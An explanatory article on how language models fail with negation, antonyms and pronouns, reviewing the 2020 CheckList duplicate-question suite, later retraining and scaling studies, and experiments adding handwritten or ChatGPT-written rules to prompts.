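# Why language models fail on negation, antonyms and pronouns, and what this does to the rules they are given in prompts

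## Negation, antonyms and pronouns, and how models are tested on them

Negation, antonyms and pronouns can reverse the meaning of a sentence, or change who it refers to, while leaving most of the text the same. Language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle them less reliably than their fluency would suggest. A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may well answer "Madrid". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions like this with and without the negation. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The eight included two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

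### How a model arrives at an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. It learns to do this in pretraining, where it predicts the next token across billions of tokens of existing text and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to correct its errors.

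A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model to continue. Questions work as prompts because answers tend to follow questions in the training text, so after "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the most likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". A base model, which has only been pretrained, just continues text in this way. Developers then train it further on a large collection of instructions with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning, and afterwards it tends to follow the instructions in a prompt. The tuned model still predicts tokens, so a rule in the prompt is more text to continue from, and it works only to the extent that it changes the probabilities of what comes next.

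The word "not" is hard to learn this way, partly because people don't often write it where it would teach a model much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) explains that a negative statement such as "Paris isn't the capital of Spain" usually carries less information than an affirmative one. Nora Kassner, who tested early models on negation, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't* that someone who gives a birth date has no reason to mention the days they weren't born. Negatives also slow people down and lead them to make more errors.

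Experiments that look inside the model use four more terms: logit, attention head, MLP neuron and activation patching. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model gives each possible next token a raw score, its logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token, so the test is whether "dog" gets a higher logit than "frog". Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head can carry the "not" to the position of "amphibian", where the model can combine the two. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) neurons transform the information at a single position, and some of them raise the logits of particular words, here perhaps the names of mammals. Activation patching tests which components matter. Researchers run the model on "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", record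 what one component does, and substitute that recording while the model processes the sentence with "not". If the preferred answer changes from "dog" to "frog", the component was helping to carry the negation.

### What a "not" applies to

A negation cue is a word or prefix that negates, such as "not", "never" or the "un-" in "unhappy". Its scope is the part of the sentence it applies to, and identifying the cue is not enough to determine the scope. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Not the first time that they pulled that off", where the scope is only "Not the first time". They did pull it off, but a reader who applied "not" to the whole sentence would conclude that they didn't.

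Small changes of form can alter the scope of a negation, as two pairs of sentences from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. "With no job will I be happy" means that no job would make the speaker happy, whereas "With no job I will be happy" means that the speaker will be happy without a job. In the second pair, which is closer to how rules are written, "You cannot go" forbids going, while "You can not go", with the stress on "not", permits not going. Some sentences have no settled scope. "Everybody didn't leave", for example, can mean that nobody left or that only some people did.

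### Opposites with and without a middle

An antonym is a word that means the opposite of another; for example, "pessimistic" is the antonym of "optimistic". Putting "not" in front of a word only sometimes gives the meaning of its antonym. A patient who is not dead is alive, but soup that is not hot may be lukewarm rather than cold.

Logicians distinguish contradictory opposites from contrary ones. Two statements are contradictory when exactly one of them must be true, like "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006). Contrary statements, such as "He is happy" and "He is sad", cannot both be true but can both be false, since he may be neither. Adding "not" to a simple statement normally gives its contradictory. Swapping in an antonym often gives only a contrary, which is a stronger claim than the negation. "The soup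 is cold" implies "The soup is not hot", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the soup may be lukewarm.

"Dead" and "alive" behave like contradictories because a creature that has lived must be one or the other. Aristotle still classed such pairs as contraries (one of his examples was "sick" and "well") because neither word is true of someone who doesn't exist. For testing a language model, the relevant property is whether a pair allows a middle state.

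In everyday speech, people say "I'm not happy about it" when they mean they are annoyed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widespread tendency to hear a plain denial as the stronger, opposite claim. Yet Truong and colleagues point out that "not unattractive" does not imply "attractive". So a test writer who marks "not happy" and "sad" as having the same meaning has made a debatable choice, and a model that gives a different answer isn't obviously wrong.

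### Who "she" is

Two expressions co-refer when they pick out the same person or thing, and the earlier one is the antecedent of the later. In "Tara told Michael that she had failed the exam", "she" co-refers with "Tara". If "she" is replaced with "he", the pronoun refers to Michael instead. In "Tara told Anna that she had failed the exam", the grammar allows either woman, and only context can show which one is meant. A possible antecedent can also be a thing. In a later chapter, Jurafsky and Martin contrast "Maryam has a theorem. She is exciting", where "she" refers to Maryam, with the same text ending "It is exciting", where "it" refers to the theorem.

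Some attention heads in language models link a mention of a person to an earlier mention of the same person. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "as she got some expert opinions on the damage to her home", such a head connects "her" to "she". A model with such a head may still answer incorrectly when asked whose home it was.

### Why an average score hides the problem

In all of these cases, changing only one or two words changes the correct answer. For example, if a man owns a dog, he owns a mammal, but if he does not own a dog, he may or may not own a mammal, since he could have a cat. A model that ignored the "not" would get the second case wrong but still seem competent on most other questions.

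Failures on negation can have little effect on a model's overall score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and negation decides the answer to 40 of them. A model that gets 90% of the other 960 right but only 10 of the 40 scores 87.4%. If its developers then fix the problem so that it gets 36 of the 40 right, its score rises by only 2.6 points, to 90.0%, and people might attribute the gain to something else.

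Yoon and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3-12B-IT to stop repeating its original answers under negation. On five sets of questions held out of training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%. The model's average over four general benchmarks (standard tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning) fell from 78.04 to 77.68. The researchers wanted that average to hold steady, because this meant the training had done little damage elsewhere. But someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the model had become very slightly worse.

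The remedy is to write tests in which the small word determines the answer. Truong and colleagues chose their material this way, and a test suite from 2020 does the same with pairs of questions that may or may not be duplicates.

### Minimal pairs, and reacting without being right

The standard test uses a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested, such as the presence of "not". If the model's outputs differ, that feature caused the difference. Scoring needs care because the output can change in response to the feature and still be wrong.

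Zhou and colleagues observed the completion "An animal that cannot fly is a bird." The invented logits below show how a model could arrive at it.

| Prompt | Logit of "bird" | Logit of "dog" | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that can fly is a | 9 | 4 | bird (right) |
| An animal that cannot fly is a | 7 | 6 | bird (wrong) |

The negation has had a large effect. The ratio of two words' probabilities is *e* raised to the power of the gap between their logits, so "bird" has fallen from about 148 times as probable as "dog" to less than three times. But "bird" is still the more probable word, when it should be the less probable one.

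Zhou and colleagues measured separately whether negation moves a model toward the right answer and whether the model gives that answer. Δ is the logit of the answer that fits the negated prompt minus the logit of the answer that fits the plain one, here "dog" minus "bird". The model is accurate on a negated prompt if Δ is above zero, and sensitive to the negation if Δ is higher on the negated prompt than on the plain one. In the table, Δ rises from −5 on the plain prompt to −1 on the negated one, so the model is sensitive but inaccurate.

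They tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) on 648 such pairs. Accuracy was 91.8 to 96.5% on the plain prompts and 45.2 to 57.6% on the negated ones, where chance would give 50%. Yet sensitivity was 95.1 to 97.8%, so the "not" almost always affected the model's output, but about half the time too weakly to change its answer. These are small models without instruction tuning, choosing between two candidate answers, so the percentages should not be read as a forecast for a current chatbot.

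A model can also overreact to a cue such as "not". A model that flips its answer whenever the input contains "not" would score well on a test made up entirely of pairs where the answer should flip, but given "Not the first time that they pulled that off", it would wrongly answer that they had failed. A good test set therefore needs some cases where the cue appears and the answer stays the same.

### What this means for a written rule

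Suppose a clinic's prompt tells its assistant, "Do not share her file unless he agrees." Earlier text mentions a patient named Anna, her husband Tom and a male doctor. To follow the rule, the model has to connect "her" with Anna and "he" with Tom, and apply "not" to the sharing. It also has to handle a second negation, since "unless he agrees" means "if he does not agree". If the model ignores the "not", it shares the file only if Tom does not agree. If it connects "he" with the doctor, it shares the file when the doctor agrees, even if Tom has not.

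If the model gets each of those three things right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole rule right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The 90% is hypothetical and real errors probably cluster, but the model can hardly follow a rule more reliably than it handles the word it finds hardest.

More rules may not help either, since they are written in the same sort of language. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023), adding written rules to the prompt lowered a small model's score on identifying duplicate questions from 71.12 to 67.71.

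## The duplicate-question test suite of 2020

People on Quora, a question-and-answer website, often ask the same thing in different words. The Quora Question Pairs dataset contains about 400,000 pairs of their questions, each labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. "Who is king of sports?" and "Who is the king?" are labeled as different. The standard is fairly loose, since "How much does it cost to build an Android app in India?" counts as a duplicate of the same question about "a basic Android app".

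By 2020, researchers had trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa to estimate the probability that two questions were duplicates. The models got 91.1% and 91.3% of the dataset's test pairs right, which is better than people do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) then tested them on pairs in which a small word determines whether the questions are duplicates. On several of these tests, RoBERTa got nearly every pair wrong.

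### How CheckList builds a test

The method, CheckList, borrows from software engineering, where testers often check one small behaviour at a time without looking at the code. The tester draws up a grid. Each row is a capability the task may require, such as negation, coreference, knowledge of synonyms and antonyms, or robustness to typos. Each column is one of three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple cases with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as misspelling "getting" as "gettnig" in one question, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. The model fails only if its answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. A directional expectation test makes a change that should matter in a predictable way. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population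 of England?" are duplicates, but if the tester replaces "England" with "Turkey" in one of them, the model should answer that they are different.

Most of the cases come from templates, which are sentences with blanks that the software fills with every combination of words from the tester's lists. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs and three things make 12 sentences. RoBERTa itself can suggest words for a blank, and WordNet, a database of word meanings, supplies antonyms, but a person decides which to keep.

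Templates make it easy to produce many cases. The question-pair suite has 53 tests, and Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, count about 46,000 minimum functionality cases in it, 13,000 directional ones and 3,000 for invariance. But the cases in one test may all share a single sentence frame. A failure rate of 100% on antonyms therefore partly reflects how a model handles questions that begin "How can I become", as well as how it handles antonyms.

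### What BERT and RoBERTa got wrong

Four of the minimum functionality tests bear directly on negation, antonyms and pronouns.

| Test | Example pair | Right answer | BERT failure rate | RoBERTa failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More X = less antonym of X | How can I become more optimistic? / How can I become less pessimistic? | same | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| Simple negation | How can I become a person who is not biased? / … a biased person? | different | 18.6% | 0.0% |
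| Negated antonym | How can I become a positive person? / … a person who is not negative? | same | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| "He" against "she" | If Joshua and Chloe were alone, do you think he would reject her? / … do you think she would reject him? | different | 79.0% | 96.6% |

With two possible answers, random guessing would fail half the time. Both models failed more often than that on three of the four tests.

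A model like this can get 91% on the benchmark because the dataset contains few pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) point out in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* that a model can therefore learn to measure how many words two questions share, which will usually give the right answer.

Models can also score well on the benchmark sentences that contain a negation and still misread negation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. On the 18% of benchmark sentences that contain a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. Yet BERT failed 84.8% of cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and RoBERTa failed 30.2% of cases like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Presumably most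 reviews with a "not" in them contain plenty of other hints about the reviewer's opinion.

### Is RoBERTa just following surface cues?

RoBERTa's perfect score on simple negation is odd given its other results. One possible explanation is that it answers "different" whenever a polarity word (here "not", "less" or an antonym) appears in only one of the two questions, and "same" when only the pronouns are swapped. The failure rates that this strategy and some even cruder ones would produce are easy to calculate.

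| Strategy | More X = less antonym | Simple negation | Negated antonym | "He" against "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "same" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always answer "different" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Different" if a polarity word appears in only one question, otherwise "same" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, as measured | 100% | 0% | 88.6% | 96.6% |
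| BERT, as measured | 69.4% | 18.6% | 81.6% | 79.0% |

The polarity-word strategy comes very close to RoBERTa's results. It also shows why a 0% failure rate on simple negation does not prove understanding. Every pair in that test has the answer "different", so a model could pass it without reading the questions.

A model that understood the "not" would answer "different" to the simple negations and "same" to the negated antonyms. BERT answered "different" to 81.4% of the simple negations and to 81.6% of the negated antonyms, so whether the two questions meant the same thing had practically no effect on its answer. RoBERTa's figures were 100% and 88.6%, so it distinguished the two kinds of pair a little better.

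The polarity-word reading can't explain all of RoBERTa's errors. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced an adjective with a synonym ("more vocal", "more outspoken"), RoBERTa wrongly answered "different" 39.2% of the time, even though the pairs contained no polarity word. Some of its failures on "less pessimistic" may therefore come from the new adjective alone. Meaningful words also don't always lead RoBERTa to answer "different". It failed 78.0% of pairs like "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?", where the extra word changes the question. It always distinguished life "before becoming an agent" from life "after becoming an agent", but it failed 34.4% of pairs like "before 10pm" and "after 10pm", which differ by the same two words.

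When a pair of questions is about two people, RoBERTa's answer seems to depend on the order of the names. When the names swapped places but the meaning stayed the same, it answered "different" to every pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", and to 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?". When the names stayed in order but the meaning changed, as in "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", it answered "same" every time. Joshua and Chloe also stay in order in the pronoun test, where RoBERTa nearly always answered "same".

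RoBERTa also has a published failure rate of 100% on pairs like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which seems to break this pattern but may reflect a labelling error. The right answer is "different", so the figure suggests that the model answered "same" although the names had changed places. However, Luz de Araujo and Roth noticed that the suite labels these pairs as duplicates, apparently by mistake. If Ribeiro and colleagues scored the models with those labels, RoBERTa answered "different" every time, as the name-order cue predicts, and was right on every pair.

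These strategies are inferred from the failure rates after the fact, and others might fit the results as well. Still, the failure rates make it hard to believe that RoBERTa was working out who did what to whom.

A reading-comprehension test gave similar results. The answers from a larger version of BERT depended much more on gender stereotypes than on the word "not". The model read sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and then had to answer "Who is a doctor?" When the man's name came first, as here, it wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman's name came first, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary" the bias reversed, and the model wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time.

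### Is a person who is "not negative" a "positive" person?

The most obvious objection to the suite is that some of its labels may be wrong. Something can be neither "positive" nor "negative", so a model that answers "different" may be right. If the labels in the negated-antonym test were reversed, RoBERTa's failure rate would drop from 88.6% to 11.4% and BERT's from 81.6% to 18.4%. The comparison with simple negation would also no longer hold, because "different" would be the right answer in both tests.

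The suite's label still has some support. The dataset's standard for duplicates is loose, and if "an Android app" and "a basic Android app" make duplicate questions, "positive" and "not negative" probably do too. The label also fits everyday usage, since people tend to hear a plain denial as the opposite claim. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) distinguish a semantic view of negation, which concerns what a sentence strictly means, from a pragmatic one, which concerns how people use it. They observe that nearly all tests of language models take the semantic view, and their own tests on the pragmatic view gave a much more optimistic picture of the models. The choice of view can therefore change how well models appear to do, although here the pragmatic view supports the label that makes them look worse.

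Vahtola and colleagues made the same choice in a later test set, where "I'm not innocent" is the correct paraphrase of "I'm guilty". They also removed bad opposites, such as "hungry" and "thirsty", by hand. That seems the right remedy, though it would be better still to report pairs with a middle ground separately from pairs without one. "Invisible" and "visible" have little room between them, so a model that answers "different" there is clearly wrong.

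The objection is much weaker against the other tests. "More optimistic" and "less pessimistic" describe movement in the same direction along one scale, so it doesn't matter much whether the scale has a middle. The objection is weaker still against the pronoun test, because whether he would reject her and whether she would reject him are different questions, whoever "he" and "she" are. RoBERTa failed those two tests 100% and 96.6% of the time, and the objection about "not negative" doesn't explain those failures.

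### Training the failures away

Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on part of the suite. Their score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the Quora dataset and the average pass rate on the suite, so a high value on one cannot make up for a low value on the other. Training raised the score from 74.70 to 93.29 on fresh cases of the same 53 tests. When they held out a whole class of tests from training, such as everything on negation, and then measured the model on that class, the score was only 75.75. BERT had learned the templates it saw, but very little of this carried over to other features of language.

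Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe AdaTest, a system that uses a language model to help people write tests. A person starts with a few test sentences on a topic, and OpenAI's GPT-3 writes many similar ones. The software runs these on the model under test and shows the person the ones that come closest to failing. The person keeps the valid ones, which go into GPT-3's next prompt, so its suggestions gradually move towards sentences that the tested model gets wrong.

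One user tested a commercial Microsoft product that rates text as positive or negative. It gave "This is not good" a 0% chance of being positive, which is correct, but gave "I didn't think the pizza was any good" 28% and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 94%. CheckList's template for negated positive statements had found a failure rate of 0% on the same product. Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

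Ribeiro and Lundberg then used AdaTest to repair a larger version of RoBERTa, which had failure rates above 20% on 22 of the 53 question-pair tests. For the test "more X = less antonym of X", they trained the model on pairs such as "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?", and it learned to call them duplicates. But AdaTest then revealed a new bug. The model also answered "same" to pairs of the form "more X" and "more antonym of X", which are opposites, and to unrelated pairs such as "more British" and "less American". It had replaced one shortcut with another, and none of the suite's 53 tests covered exactly these cases. Another round of tests and training removed the new shortcut.

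They repeated this cycle for six tests that the model had failed badly, averaging about three rounds and 42 examples per test. The repaired model passed 11 tests that it had failed before and still passed every test it had passed before. For comparison, they trained the same model on CheckList's template cases, which often fixed some tests and broke others. The difference was clearest on PAWS, a separate set of question pairs with scrambled word order, where counting shared words doesn't help. The original model got 44.4% of these right. Training on template cases lowered this to 32.9%, while training with AdaTest raised it to 53.8%, which is still not much better than chance.

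### Larger models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked whether model size alone would solve the problem. They trained 19 models, ranging from 60 million to about 13 billion parameters, on the Quora data. All scored above 89% on that dataset but did much worse on the suite, where one small model averaged only 51%.

Increasing model size helped less than one might hope. T5-11B has about 30 times as many parameters as the larger RoBERTa, but both scored 95% or more on 24 of the 53 tests. T5-11B scored below 60% on 8 tests, compared with 15 for RoBERTa, so most of the gain was in having fewer very low scores. On over a fifth of the tests, accuracy fell by 10% or more at some step up in size within the T5 family. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better than T5-11B.

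On seven tests, no model scored above 60%. These include "More X = less antonym of X" and a test on irrelevant preambles. The tests on negated antonyms and on "he" versus "she" are not among the seven, so at least one model presumably did better on those.

The results on these seven tests need some caution. The seven include "Is Sean hurting Ethan?", the test with the apparently mistaken label. If the mistake was still in the data, low scores on that test would mean that the models were right. Gupta and colleagues also mark "less hopeful" and "more hopeless" as "not duplicates" in their list of examples, which contradicts their description of the antonym test. This may be only a misprint, but if they scored the models that way, a low score on that test would mean that the models had correctly recognised the pairs as duplicates.

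*Functionality learning through specification instructions* also ran the suite on ChatGPT and other models that take their task from a prompt, with and without written rules. There seems to be no published run on a model from 2025 or 2026. Running one would not be hard, since the suite is free to download and a tester only has to supply a file with the model's probability for each pair. But the questions have been public since 2020, so a recent model may well have been trained on them, which would make a good score difficult to interpret.

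Researchers have also turned to other methods. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists drawbacks of CheckList, including the work of designing templates and the difficulty of testing how several capabilities interact. It also names newer tools that use language models to help write the tests. Researchers who study negation in current models have mostly written new questions, as Yoon and colleagues did. Today's best models would probably pass most of the 2020 suite, but nobody appears to have published the results.

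## A list of rules added to the prompt

Retraining a model to fix its failures on a test suite takes time and computing power, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps the model's parameters private. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, first posted in 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth instead wrote one rule for each behaviour in the suite and put the whole list into the prompt. If this worked, a developer could fix a model that mixed up "he" and "she" by adding a sentence to its prompt.

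On average, the list of rules helped the larger models a little. But on duplicate questions, six of the seven models did worse with the handwritten rules than without them.

### What the prompts contained

Luz de Araujo and Roth built each prompt from up to four modules:

- The task description is a short question, such as "Do those questions have the same meaning?"
- The exemplars are four solved examples from the task's training data.
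- The specifications are a numbered list of rules, under an instruction to follow them.
- The rationale module asks the model to name the rules that apply and explain its reasoning before it answers.

Comparing prompts with and without a module shows what that module contributes. Prompts with only the task description averaged 75 tokens. Adding exemplars raised the average to 391, and adding handwritten rules as well raised it to 1,038.

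The experiment covered four tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, detecting hate speech, and deciding whether two questions have the same meaning (PARA). The PARA test cases come from the 2020 suite. The four suites test 144 behaviours (functionalities) in total, and each behaviour had one rule. Each prompt listed only the rules for its own task. A PARA prompt therefore listed 53 rules, one of which was written for the kind of question pair being tested.

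The seven models were small by current standards. Five were instruction-tuned models from Google's Flan-T5 family, with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. The sixth, Zephyr, was a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The seventh was ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), whose size OpenAI has not disclosed.

### Two versions of every rule

One of the two researchers read through the test cases and wrote the first set of rules by hand, averaging 10 words each. For the second set, they showed ChatGPT the name of each functionality with a few of its test cases, usually six, and asked for a general rule that explained them. The researchers then graded ChatGPT's rules, which average 37 words, from A (correct) to D (irrelevant or invalid).

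| Behaviour tested | Handwritten rule | ChatGPT's rule, in outline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation | "an adjective and its negation have different meanings" | Becoming a certain type of person differs from becoming a person who is not that type | A |
| Negated antonym | "an adjective and its negated antonym have the same meaning" | Becoming X is the same as becoming a person who is not the antonym of X | A |
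| More X = less antonym of X | "more X" and "less antonym(X)" have the same meaning | The antonym of becoming more X is becoming less X | D |
| "He" against "she" | "he" and "she" have different meanings | If the genders are reversed and the questions mean the same, the answer is "no" | C |

ChatGPT described the two negation tests correctly. Its rule for "more X" does not compare the two questions. Its pronoun rule contradicts itself, because questions that mean the same should get a "yes".

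The handwritten rules are correct, but a model needs some skill to use them. The antonym rule helps only if the model already knows that "pessimistic" is the antonym of "optimistic". The pronoun rule gives even less guidance, because it omits the step of working out who "he" and "she" refer to.

### How the scores work

The pass rate of a functionality is the share of its test cases that the model gets right. The suite score is the plain average of these pass rates, so a functionality with few cases counts as much as one with many. Luz de Araujo and Roth then combined the suite score *S* with the model's score *D* on an ordinary dataset, such as the Quora pairs for PARA, using the same harmonic mean as in their retraining experiments:

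*G* = 2 × *D* × *S* / (*D* + *S*)

Suppose a model gets 90% of the Quora pairs right and has pass rates of 100%, 80% and 30% on a suite of three functionalities. Its suite score is the average of the three pass rates, 70%, and *G* is 2 × 90 × 70 / 160, or 78.75. If the suite score were 20%, *G* would be 32.7, although the ordinary average of 90 and 20 is 55.

A very low pass rate on one of the 53 functionalities can still have little effect on the overall scores. If *D* and *S* are both 80% and the pass rate on one functionality falls from 100% to zero, the suite score drops by 1.9 points and *G* by slightly less than one.

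### Which models gained

The table gives *G* for prompts with exemplars, before and after adding the handwritten rules. The average covers all four tasks, with hate speech counted twice because it has two datasets. The average also includes the runs with some rules held out.

| Model | Parameters | Average, no rules | Average, rules | PARA, no rules | PARA, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | 80 million | 38.28 | 38.17 | 69.71 | 68.94 |
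| Flan-T5-Base | 250 million | 56.60 | 55.00 | 78.05 | 74.14 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 780 million | 60.66 | 59.96 | 81.91 | 77.81 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 billion | 64.11 | 65.28 | 87.88 | 87.59 |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 47.09 | 48.71 | 78.41 | 77.82 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 64.89 | 66.23 | 84.69 | 82.26 |
| ChatGPT | undisclosed | 59.62 | 60.91 | 77.30 | 80.13 |

The four larger models gained between 1.2 and 1.6 points on average, and the three smaller ones lost up to 1.6. Only ChatGPT gained on PARA. All seven PARA differences are statistically significant, although those for Flan-T5-XL and Zephyr are tiny.

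Much of the average gain came from the two hate-speech datasets, where Flan-T5-XXL gained 4.6 and 6.8 points. It lost 2.4 on PARA. The difference is probably because many of the hate-speech rules define what counts as hateful, for example whether abuse aimed at an object does. A model can't work out the researchers' definition alone, so these rules give it new information, whereas many PARA rules only describe how English works. The rules lowered scores most on tests of negation, antonyms and pronouns.

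The rules lowered scores less when the prompt also included exemplars. Without exemplars, the rules cut Flan-T5-XXL's PARA score from 84.51 to 76.43 and Flan-T5-Large's from 81.79 to 72.06. The best PARA score in the experiment, 87.89, came from Flan-T5-XL with a prompt that contained only the task description and the two questions.

ChatGPT did slightly better with its own rules than with the handwritten ones, scoring 81.47 on PARA. ChatGPT's rules also raised Zephyr's score from 78.41 to 79.73, but they lowered Flan-T5-XXL's sharply, to 77.13. Most models had a higher average with the handwritten rules.

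Asking for a rationale lowered ChatGPT's PARA score with rules and exemplars from 80.13 to 69.06, and Zephyr's from 77.82 to 51.91. No other model wrote rationales. Flan-T5-XXL ignored the request or copied out the list of rules, and the smaller models ignored it. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers allowed only 150 extra tokens for the rationale, and ChatGPT sometimes ran out before reaching an answer. Leaving out the unfinished responses raised the scores, but they stayed below those without rationales. Some of ChatGPT's rationales also applied rules that were irrelevant to the case.

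### Removing the rule that applies

A model can score higher with rules in its prompt without following them. To check for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth tested each functionality again after removing the one rule written for it. In a stricter version, they removed every rule of the same class, such as all those on negation. If a model is following the rules, its gains should shrink or vanish when the relevant rule is removed.

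They ranked the functionalities by how much the full list had changed their pass rates, averaged over models and prompts, and then ranked them again with rules removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of functionalities that kept their order minus the share that swapped. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With the relevant rule removed, τ was 0.89, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. With the whole class removed, it was 0.85. They concluded that the list as a whole mattered more than even the most relevant rule in it.

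These two figures probably overstate the point. Each ranking measures change from the same baseline, so any chance error in the baseline pushes both rankings in the same direction. The pass rates are also averages over seven models, some of which could hardly use rules at all. The handwritten list also repeats itself. Of the 53 PARA rules, 21 have exactly the same wording as another rule, and "questions about different people have different meanings" appears five times. Removing one copy leaves the others in place. In one published example, ChatGPT correctly distinguished what an assistant "should" and "should not" worry about after the researchers had removed the rule for such pairs. It cited an identically worded rule that was still on the list. Removing a whole class of rules should take out most of the copies, though, and doing so changed the ranking only slightly more.

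Flan-T5-XXL's PARA score was 82.26 with all the rules, 82.23 without the relevant one and 82.28 without that rule's class. The relevant rule made almost no difference, so it is hard to say that the model was following it. Adding the list still lowered the score by more than two points, which suggests that the list as a whole shifted the model's answers, perhaps by making "yes" more likely. For the other Flan-T5 models and Zephyr, removing the relevant rule changed the score by at most 0.13.

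ChatGPT, by contrast, seemed to follow some of its rules. With exemplars, the full list raised its score from 77.30 to 80.13, and removing the relevant rule lowered it to 78.01, so about three quarters of the gain depended on that rule. Without exemplars, removing the rule turned a gain of 0.7 points into a loss of 0.8. But with exemplars, removing the rule's whole class left ChatGPT at 78.78, slightly better than removing the one rule, so related rules can mislead a model when the right one is missing.

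When ChatGPT did name the rules it was applying, naming the correct one only weakly predicted a correct answer. On PARA with exemplars, the correlation between the two across individual cases was 0.16.

### Prompt length and other limits

The rules more than doubled the length of a prompt, so perhaps any long text would have had the same effect. To check this, Luz de Araujo and Roth correlated the length of each prompt with the share of models that answered it correctly. The correlation over all the data was −0.02, practically zero.

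That rules out a simple effect in which longer prompts always do worse. The length of the rules could still have done some harm, though. Exemplars also lengthen a prompt, and they usually helped, but their benefit could have hidden any harm from the added length. Replacing the rules with irrelevant text of the same length would be a better check, but the experiment had no such condition.

The scores come from single runs, and each rule had only one handwritten wording. All the data is in English. The models are several generations old, and the larger ones gained more from the rules, so a current model might well use the same list properly.

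### What the researchers did next

Luz de Araujo's doctoral thesis, *Specification overfitting in NLP systems* (2025), compares the rule lists with his earlier experiments on retraining. He uses "specification overfitting" to mean that a system gets better at a stated objective but worse at the task or at other requirements. After retraining on a hate-speech test suite, BERT got over 99% of new cases from the suite right, but its score on a set of real tweets fell from 69.7 to 63.5. Prompts with rules showed much less overfitting of this kind, since models scored about the same whether or not the relevant rule was in the list.

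Luz de Araujo counts this in favour of prompting. But a model that ignores a rule can't overfit to it either, and that seems the better explanation for the Flan-T5 models.

In later experiments he and his colleagues gave models a persona, such as an expert in some field, and added irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour. These details often lowered accuracy, even in the largest models. Again, only the largest models became more robust when they were explicitly told how a persona should and shouldn't affect their answers.

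### How many rules a model can follow at once

Since 2025, other researchers have measured how well models follow rules as the number of rules grows. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) told 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them.

That result is out of date. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that newer models included all 500 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750. Arize acknowledges that including a word is only a stand-in for following rules in general.

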